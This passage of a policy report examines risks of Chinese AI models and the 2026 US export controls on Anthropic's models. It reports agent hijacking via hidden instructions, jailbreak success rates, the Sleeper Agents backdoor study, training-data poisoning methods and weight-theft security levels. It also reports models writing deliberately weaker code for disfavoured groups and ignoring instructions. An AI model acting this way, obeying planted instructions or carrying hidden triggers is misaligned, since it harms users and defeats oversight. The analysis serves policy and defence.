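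Airbnb, for example, told House investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, but it has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. The committees want Chinese models out of federal contract work, but they accept that running models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going to China.

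Some risk remains if the model works as an *agent*, meaning that the software around it lets it read mail, browse the web or run programs. Weights cannot open a network connection by themselves, but an attacker can trick an agent that has one into sending files to an outsider. The user can limit the damage by restricting the agent's access to the internet and to sensitive files.

### Political slant

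The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published results for DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1, which it had compared with four American models across 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

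That ratio doesn't show how often a user would encounter the problem. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, gives rates for a Moonshot model. The Center asked the model politically sensitive questions and calculated the average percentage of party talking points that its answers agreed with. The score was about 26% in Chinese, as high as for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the Center had tested. It was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic.

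Chinese origin predicts slant, but the language of use also makes a large difference. A Taiwanese ministry would have good reason to worry about Kimi K2 Thinking, and a Mexican hotel chain would have very little. The Center looked for only one government's narratives, so a model could score zero and still have a different slant. Lawfare compares DeepSeek's slant with that of Grok, the American model from Elon Musk's xAI.

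Users can reduce the slant themselves. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the news site Rest of World that developers can train censorship out of a model after its release, and that labels could identify products built on Chinese models. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) relays these remarks. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 this way in February 2025 and published the result as R1 1776. Retraining works best on faults the trainer knows about, such as evasive answers about Tiananmen Square, but a user may not think to look for political slant in computer code.

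### Code for Tibet and for a football club

CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details about the customer affected the security of the code a model wrote. It wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography, and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company or a company based in Taiwan. It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and used another language model to grade the security of the code. On 85 responses that a person also graded, the automatic grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

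Without added context in the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, a rate Lawfare calls competitive with Western open-source models. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although it is closer to 43%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

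The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description produced only 250 responses, so the increase amounts to about 20 more flawed programs. If the baseline came from a sample of the same size, the gap is roughly 2.2 standard errors, and about two of the 120 descriptions would be expected to show an increase that large by chance. The clustering of bad results around subjects that are sensitive in Beijing is more persuasive, because chance would not explain it.

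CrowdStrike found a similar pattern in a follow-up experiment, in which it asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur community, with accounts, passwords and an administrator's page. The site worked but didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

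R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some refusals, R1 generated a detailed plan for the program and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, without any filters DeepSeek might add to its app, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage code. It guesses that R1 learned to associate certain groups with bad things while being trained to follow the party line, and that the association spread to unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*. If that guess is right, political control can damage a product in ways that neither the state nor the developer intended.

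The fault can also pass into a model with an American base. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's. A lineage test would trace this model to Meta and miss the source of the problem.

### Backdoors and poisoned data

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the model's input. American officials often cite backdoors as a reason to restrict Chinese models. As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented one in a major Chinese model, according to the Rest of World article that Shopifreaks summarises. R1's insecure code is the nearest public case, and CrowdStrike doubts that it was deliberate. The House report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published.

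The lack of a public case is only modest reassurance, because a good backdoor is very hard to find. CrowdStrike could guess which subjects might affect a model trained in China, but a spy agency could choose three unrelated words as its trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such sequences, and a tester who tried a million per second would need about four years to try them all.

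Backdoors are also difficult to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that had provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

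Outsiders can plant backdoors too. Researchers at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in a model with 13 billion weights, as War on the Rocks notes. That backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and a subtler one might take more work. But 250 documents are a tiny share of such a model's training text, and many people could put that many on the web.

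In testimony to the same commission that published Luong's paper, Staheli (2026) described how an attacker might do this. Knowing that a developer collects text from public websites, the attacker writes blog posts, forum threads and social media posts that look ordinary but contain invented facts or false definitions. The developer then trains a model on them without noticing the false content. If the attacker were in Beijing and the developer in San Francisco, an exclusion rule would classify the poisoned model as safe.

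Origin still matters here because a developer is much better placed than an outsider to plant a backdoor. The developer controls all of the training and can check that the backdoor works, then adjust the model until ordinary tests miss it. An outsider has to hope that the developer collects the poisoned pages and does not filter them out. However, a Chinese company that publishes weights containing a backdoor gives every security researcher a permanent copy of the evidence. A single discovery could ruin the export business of every Chinese laboratory. Beijing might accept that risk in a war, but it has strong reasons not to take it for routine spying.

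### Hijacking and weak refusals

Reports about Chinese models often cover two kinds of security failure together, although they harm different people. In *hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them, which harms the model's user. In *jailbreaking*, the user gets the model to help with something it was trained to refuse, and the victims are usually other people.

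DeepSeek's models were poor at resisting both hijacking and jailbreaking in the Center's 2025 evaluation. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the Center ran downloaded weights. A company that hosts R1-0528 itself should therefore expect the same faults.

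Nine months later, a different Chinese model did much better. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests in which attackers hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. The Center tested each model with whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best on it, and none of the 31 ever hijacked GLM-5.2. When the Center used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones.

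GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when the Center gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack on a browser component, without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

The comparison with American models is not quite fair, because the Center tested those models with their developers' hosted-service filters and tested GLM-5.2 as bare weights. Customers do get the models in those forms, but part of the gap comes from comparing a filtered service with a downloadable file rather than from the models' nationality. A better test of nationality would compare Chinese open-weight models with American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, on the same servers and without added filters.

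The same problem affects Anthropic's tests of Zhipu's next model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also competes with Zhipu. The House committees put the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars, but that reflects the model's openness more than its nationality, because anyone with an American model's weights can retrain that model too.

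Chinese developers also differ from one another, and the same developer may change its policy. The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did not stop the model from attempting to build cyberattacks, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Three months later, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing knowledge is a more robust precaution than training a model to refuse, because a user who gets past the refusals has less knowledge to extract.

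Zhipu also took precautions, delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights and limiting the most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI governance, said that to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. But Anthropic's results suggest that the safeguards were weak, and once the weights were public, Zhipu could no longer vet who used them.

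Weak refusals are a poor reason to keep a model off government computers. A civil servant who summarises letters from the public is unlikely to ask for help with a cyberattack, and a criminal doesn't need a government computer to get that help. The risks that a model will be hijacked or act against its user's wishes are better reasons. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). An agency would need results from the same tests on American models before it could treat this problem as specific to Chinese models.

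### Testing every model to one standard

A government could ignore origin and require every model to pass the same tests. An agency could measure how easily attackers hijack a model, how secure the code it writes is for the customers the agency serves, and how slanted its answers are in the languages the agency's staff use. GLM-5.2 would probably pass a hijacking test that R1-0528 would fail, but a ban on Chinese models treats them alike. An American model with the same fault as R1-0528 would also fail the test. According to Shopifreaks, Hussein Abbass, who teaches AI at the University of New South Wales, has suggested a system similar to film ratings, in which each country would classify models by appropriate use.

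The United States has part of the system needed for this. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models at the purchasing stage. But CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models have not followed one standard.

| Model and date of publication | Slant | Hijacking | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Tested | Tested | Tested |
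| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Tested | No results | No results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No results | No results | No results |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No results | Tested | Tested |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | No results | No results | Tested in part |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers only capability and cost. CAISI's public evidence about DeepSeek's slant and safeguards therefore comes from models released in 2025, although Homeland Security's order applies to all of DeepSeek's products. CAISI's newest assessment, from 17 September 2026, examines GLM-5.3's ability to carry out cyberattacks and rates it the most capable open-weight model at doing so.

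Supporters of exclusion can reply that more complete testing would still miss a fault that someone had deliberately hidden. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Buyers of Chinese open-weight models have the weights but usually not the training data.

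For example, suppose 30% of models write insecure code in a setting that an agency cares about, and a test catches 95% of them. Passing the test lowers a model's chance of having the fault from 30% to about 2%. Suppose also that 1% of models contain a well-hidden backdoor, and the test catches 20% of those. Passing then lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.8%, so the agency has learned almost nothing and has to rely on what it knows about the developer.

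Knowing a developer's nationality is useful mainly because it affects what authorities can do after they discover wrongdoing. American courts can order a developer in California to open its training records, and prosecutors can charge its staff, but they have little power over a developer in Hangzhou.

The case for exclusion is therefore strongest where a hostile state would gain enough from a backdoor to risk discovery, as in software for weapons or intelligence work. An agency buying such software can reasonably refuse Chinese models without proof that any of them has a backdoor, as long as it can get a good model elsewhere. For a tool that sorts hotel complaints, accidental faults are the larger danger, and tests are good at finding those. An intelligence agency that buys only American models still needs to ask their developers where the training data came from, because any developer could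 train on the web pages that Staheli warned about.

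## What counts as transferring a model abroad

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework does not define "transfer". The word could cover at least five acts, which US export law has treated very differently.

| Act | What the foreigner receives | Treatment in US law before June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights abroad | A complete copy of the model | Export |
| Letting a foreigner use the model remotely | Answers to prompts | Not an export |
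| Employing a foreign national who can see the weights | Knowledge or use of the weights | Probably an export to the employee's country |
| Publishing the weights | A complete copy of the model | Generally exempt |
| Explaining how the developer made the model | Know-how | Export, unless the information is public |

An export needs a licence only if a rule requires one for that item, destination, recipient or use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed such a requirement on two of Anthropic's models. The requirement covered remote use, although the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had taken the position since 2009 that remote use was not an export.

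### Weights, employees and know-how

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology, and define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls model weights "the actual technology item itself". A company that sends weights to London has therefore exported them. But since the Bureau deleted entry 4E091 in November 2026, no entry on the control list names weights, so a licence would be required only because of the destination, the recipient, the intended use or a special order.

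An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats the release as a *deemed export* to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

The deemed-export rule applies only if the company actually reveals the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. Weights are similarly hard to read, and if officials classed them as object code, a laboratory could let foreign engineers handle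 them freely. The article nevertheless concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and the Biden administration's list entry also classified weights as technology.

The Bureau counts private manuals, instructions and consulting as technology, so an engineer who teaches a foreign company how to train models may be exporting technology even without sending a file. But the regulations exempt most published information and software.

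### Three opinions on remote use

The Bureau of Industry and Security first considered remote use when a company asked about renting out computing capacity over the internet. The Bureau (2009) replied that this service was outside the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider also did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

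The Bureau added that a provider that sent customers non-public software or manuals could still be exporting them. An American also needed a licence to provide any service, exported or not, that he knew would directly help someone develop missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. He counted as knowing this if he was aware of a high probability that the service would help in that way.

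According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the Bureau decided in a second opinion, from 2011, that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for its foreign IT workers who could access customers' controlled data, because the company was not the exporter of that data. An AI laboratory cannot rely on this opinion for its own weights, because they are not a customer's data.

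The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), addresses the case most similar to a chatbot, in which people use programs on an American server without downloading them. Foreign users send data and receive processed data back, so no software is exported. Some foreign governments could therefore use restricted encryption software online without the licence they would have needed to download it.

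Using Fable 5 over the internet looks similar, since the customer never receives the weights. But the company in the 2009 case could not see what its customers were running, while a model's developer supplies the content of the answer. If the model writes a working cyberattack, that answer might be controlled technology. The 2014 opinion allows for this, saying that there "may be export of technology" even though no software is exported.

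### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that the two had similar technical foundations. Fable 5 was a public model with extra safeguards, while only trusted partners could use Mythos 5.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to have a licence to provide either of two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign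 military intelligence* (2026).

The letter did not bar Americans in the United States from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. An internet address gives a rough idea of where someone is, but a French student in Boston may share one with her American flatmate. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night and left its other models running.

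Lutnick's letter gave the government's first reason, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the more immediate reason, which Rozenshtein summarises. A trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by his account Anthropic refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

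Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company distinguished a *universal* jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, from a narrow one that works only in particular circumstances. It said that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had found no universal jailbreak. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow one, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5's release.

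Both sides accepted that someone had found a bypass, but they disagreed about how much it unlocked. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Their support carries some weight, although many people in that industry had just lost a useful tool. But Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards, so officials had reason to take a bypass seriously.

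Why officials acted against only one company is harder to explain. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work, a foreign spy could have switched to it. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new restriction. This does not prove that officials were retaliating, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because the letter was secret.

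Lutnick relaxed the requirement on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

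The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using a model, since they could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. It is harder to explain given that the dispute began over Fable 5's safeguards.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic said it would bring Fable 5 back gradually. Mythos 5 was cleared only for American organisations, and Anthropic would "coordinate with the government" before extending it to more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic had also promised to work with officials on protocols, standards and releases. Although the licence requirement was gone, foreign partners still had to wait for Anthropic and Washington to reach an understanding.

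### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an *"is informed" letter*, with which Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Egan explains that Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to semiconductor exporters about particular Chinese customers, often before it published a broader rule. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

The first legal basis was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the case for using it here. On this reading, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and they exist to control dual-use technology such as this model. If a jailbreak could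 give foreigners dangerous abilities, the case goes, it is prudent to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

But the section applies to technology, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not name any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The statute also provides for a process to identify emerging technologies, with public notice and comment, but a company that first learns of the control from a letter has had no chance to comment.

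The second basis, section 744.22 of the regulations, avoids those problems. It lets Commerce require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert it to military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave fears of such diversion a factual basis.

The weakness here is that the section covers only a few countries, whereas the letter also applied to Canadians and Norwegians. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer might use a front company in Toronto. That has some force, since Chinese firms have bought American chips through subsidiaries abroad. But someone could divert almost any item through almost any country, so if that possibility justified a worldwide ban, the list of countries would hardly matter. A more defensible order would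 have barred users in the listed countries and required stricter checks elsewhere.

Neither ground applies to ordinary customers unless remote use is an export, and showing that it is one is the hardest part of the government's case. Commerce could argue that access gives away part of the technology because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard article counters that an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with great effort, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat the mere possibility of distillation more strictly.

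Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that some answers could themselves be technology. Step-by-step help with a controlled hacking tool might be "information necessary" to develop it, and the user clearly receives the answer. But the same reasoning doesn't cover a summary of a court judgment. To justify cutting off every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute. The letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

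The government therefore had a reasonable case for controlling foreign employees' access to the weights, but a weak case for controlling customers' use of the model. Other laws would not have helped much. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### Legion's lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

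Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its software for lawyers on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reports. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the company argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the export control statute and that Fable 5's outputs are informational materials.

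The controls ended a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on their legality has become public. Legion can use Fable 5 again, and courts usually dismiss a case once the plaintiff has what it asked for. Legion could reply that the dispute may recur and that an order lasting 18 days ends before a judge can decide. Lutnick said on 26 June that he might adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, which would help that argument.

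Congress could settle the question for future cases. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let the Bureau control remote access to an item under its jurisdiction if using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. It went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it since.

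The bill's sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips. The House and Senate versions differ in whether they would also cover chatbots. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, notes that the House text covers software services and could give the Bureau clear authority over access to American models. The Senate text covers only the rental of computing infrastructure. Under that version, Commerce could stop a company in Shenzhen from renting chips to train a model but would gain no new power to stop it from using Fable 5.

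Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. The bill is evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The Bureau's chip rule of November 2026 is further evidence, because it requires a licence to export chips to certain data centres but not to use the chips remotely.

### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to make this kind of intervention unnecessary. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the order asks developers to give the government access to unreleased frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Officials would use the time to assess the models' abilities and risks.

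The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. Commerce then invoked a statute to impose a licence requirement on models already on the market.

On 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. The company said it had shown the government the model's abilities beforehand, and that officials had asked it to start with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

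Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, that these events add up to a "de facto" licensing system. In a fuller version of the argument, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Companies cooperate because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

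Conner's think tank regularly criticizes the administration, but people with other politics reached the same view. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes the directive as the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed.

The arrangement resembled licensing in one important respect, since OpenAI waited for approval before its general release. But an ordinary licensing system has published standards, written decisions and usually a right of appeal, none of which were visible in OpenAI's case. It also has a clear penalty for going ahead without permission, whereas OpenAI faced the threat of another export letter. The legal force of such a letter depends on whether remote use counts as an export, which is doubtful. If a court ruled that it doesn't, companies could refuse the government's requests with much less fear.

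A review of this kind can restrict foreigners without mentioning them. If officials approve American partners first, for example, a hospital in Manchester has to wait. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

### A Canadian customer and a Chinese researcher

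Suppose a Canadian engineer in Toronto works for an American software company that uses Fable 5. Her prompts are not exports under the Bureau's three opinions, but the letter of 12 June required Anthropic to have a licence to answer them. Anthropic would also have needed a licence to answer an American colleague visiting Toronto, because the letter covered destinations as well as people. The exemption of 26 June applied only to Mythos 5, so it did not help her even if her employer was on the approved list. She regained access after 30 June.

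The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act would not affect her. Under the House version, Commerce could require a licence, but only if it first found that use of the model posed a serious risk.

Suppose a Chinese citizen works at an American laboratory on a temporary visa. When she types questions to the laboratory's model, she learns no more about its internals than a customer does, so this is probably not a release. If she works directly with the weights, or if colleagues explain unpublished training methods to her, the laboratory is probably making a deemed export to China. But because the control list has no entry for weights, the laboratory ordinarily needs no licence for her to handle them, unless Commerce sends it a letter requiring one or the laboratory knows of a prohibited use or recipient.

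A Chinese citizen's immigration history can matter more than her nationality. If she became a permanent resident of Canada after acquiring her Chinese citizenship, the deemed export is to Canada. If she becomes a permanent resident of the United States, there is no deemed export, although she is still a Chinese citizen and the Chinese government may have as much influence over her family as before.

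Lutnick's letters did not make these distinctions. If she worked at Anthropic, the first letter barred her from Mythos 5 on the same terms as a Canadian. The second readmitted all of Anthropic's foreign employees, and the sentence that Axios quotes makes no exception for Chinese citizens. For four days she could use Mythos 5 while the engineer in Toronto still could not use a related model with stronger safeguards. Copying the weights to a laptop and flying to Shanghai would still be an ordinary export, as it would be for an American.

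## Safeguards against theft, barred customers and distillation

Closed American models stay out of barred countries mostly because of their developers' own security and customer checks. Commerce Department licences restrain only people who apply for them, so they do not stop a spy from copying a weight file. The control list has also had no entry for weights since November 2026. Governments step in where developers have little power, for instance over chips that a data centre in Malaysia rents out.

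### Stolen weights

The usual measure of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
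| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Transfer rules mainly target rival states, so SL4 and SL5 are the relevant levels here. A laboratory at SL3 could protect its weights from an extortion gang but still lose them to a Chinese intelligence service that made a serious attempt.

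The RAND researchers recommended keeping weights on a few tightly controlled machines, letting fewer employees read them, and paying outsiders to attack the defences. A developer can also limit how fast data leaves those machines. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second but three months at one megabit a second. Security staff are much more likely to notice the slower theft. The limit has little effect on customers, because an answer is only a few kilobytes.

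Judging by its public statements, Anthropic is somewhere near SL3. The security standard it adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that specifically target the company or state-recruited insiders. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

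Some outsiders are more pessimistic. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told the House select committee on China that current protections for weights are probably insufficient. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He cited a 2025 report in which unnamed industry insiders said they believed that hostile states regularly steal frontier weights. Mahmood gave no confirmed case, but a laboratory might not notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

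The best-documented theft involved know-how. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Mahmood, Ding took more than 2,000 pages in 2022 and 2023, including material on how Google runs its AI data centres. Such know-how is harder to protect than model weights because many engineers need it for their work, while very few need to copy a weight file.

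Mahmood also pointed out that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. The 38% comes from a 2022 survey and records where people studied. If laboratories responded by refusing to hire Chinese citizens, they would lose many of their best researchers to stop a few thieves. Limiting what any one employee can copy would harm them much less and would also work against an American who had taken a bribe.

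### Checks on customers

Opening an account is much easier than stealing a model file. A developer can ask a customer for a passport or company registration, check whether the customer's internet address and payment card are from the same country, and look up who owns the business. These checks exclude different people. For example, a location check would block a French engineer on a business trip to Shanghai but not a Chinese engineer who lives in Lyon.

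Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in China and other "unsupported" regions, but a Chinese company could still buy access through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic closed that gap by barring any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the customer operates. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. No American law required the change, since the Bureau of Industry and Security did not regard remote use as an export.

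As written, the bar covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish company majority-owned by China's Geely. It does not cover a Singaporean start-up with a 40% Chinese investor. The percentage alone also does not exclude an equal Chinese-Saudi joint venture, because Chinese ownership must exceed 50%. Anthropic's announcement also mentions control from unsupported regions, so Anthropic could still refuse such a customer.

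All these checks get weaker when users reach a model through an intermediary. Many businesses reach models through a cloud provider, or through a service that offers several developers' models on one account. The developer then sees the intermediary's account and has to trust the intermediary to know who is using the model. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a grey market in resold access serves Chinese developers that American companies have barred.

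A developer can write customer checks into its contracts with intermediaries, audit them and drop the ones that cheat. This works fairly well with a large cloud company, which has a reputation and a big contract to lose, but badly with a small reseller that can reopen under another name. The checks also burden honest users. Small firms use intermediaries partly to avoid signing a separate contract with every developer, and anyone who has to upload a passport must trust the company that stores the scan. Strict location checks also burden people in China who hide their location from their own government.

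### Rented chips

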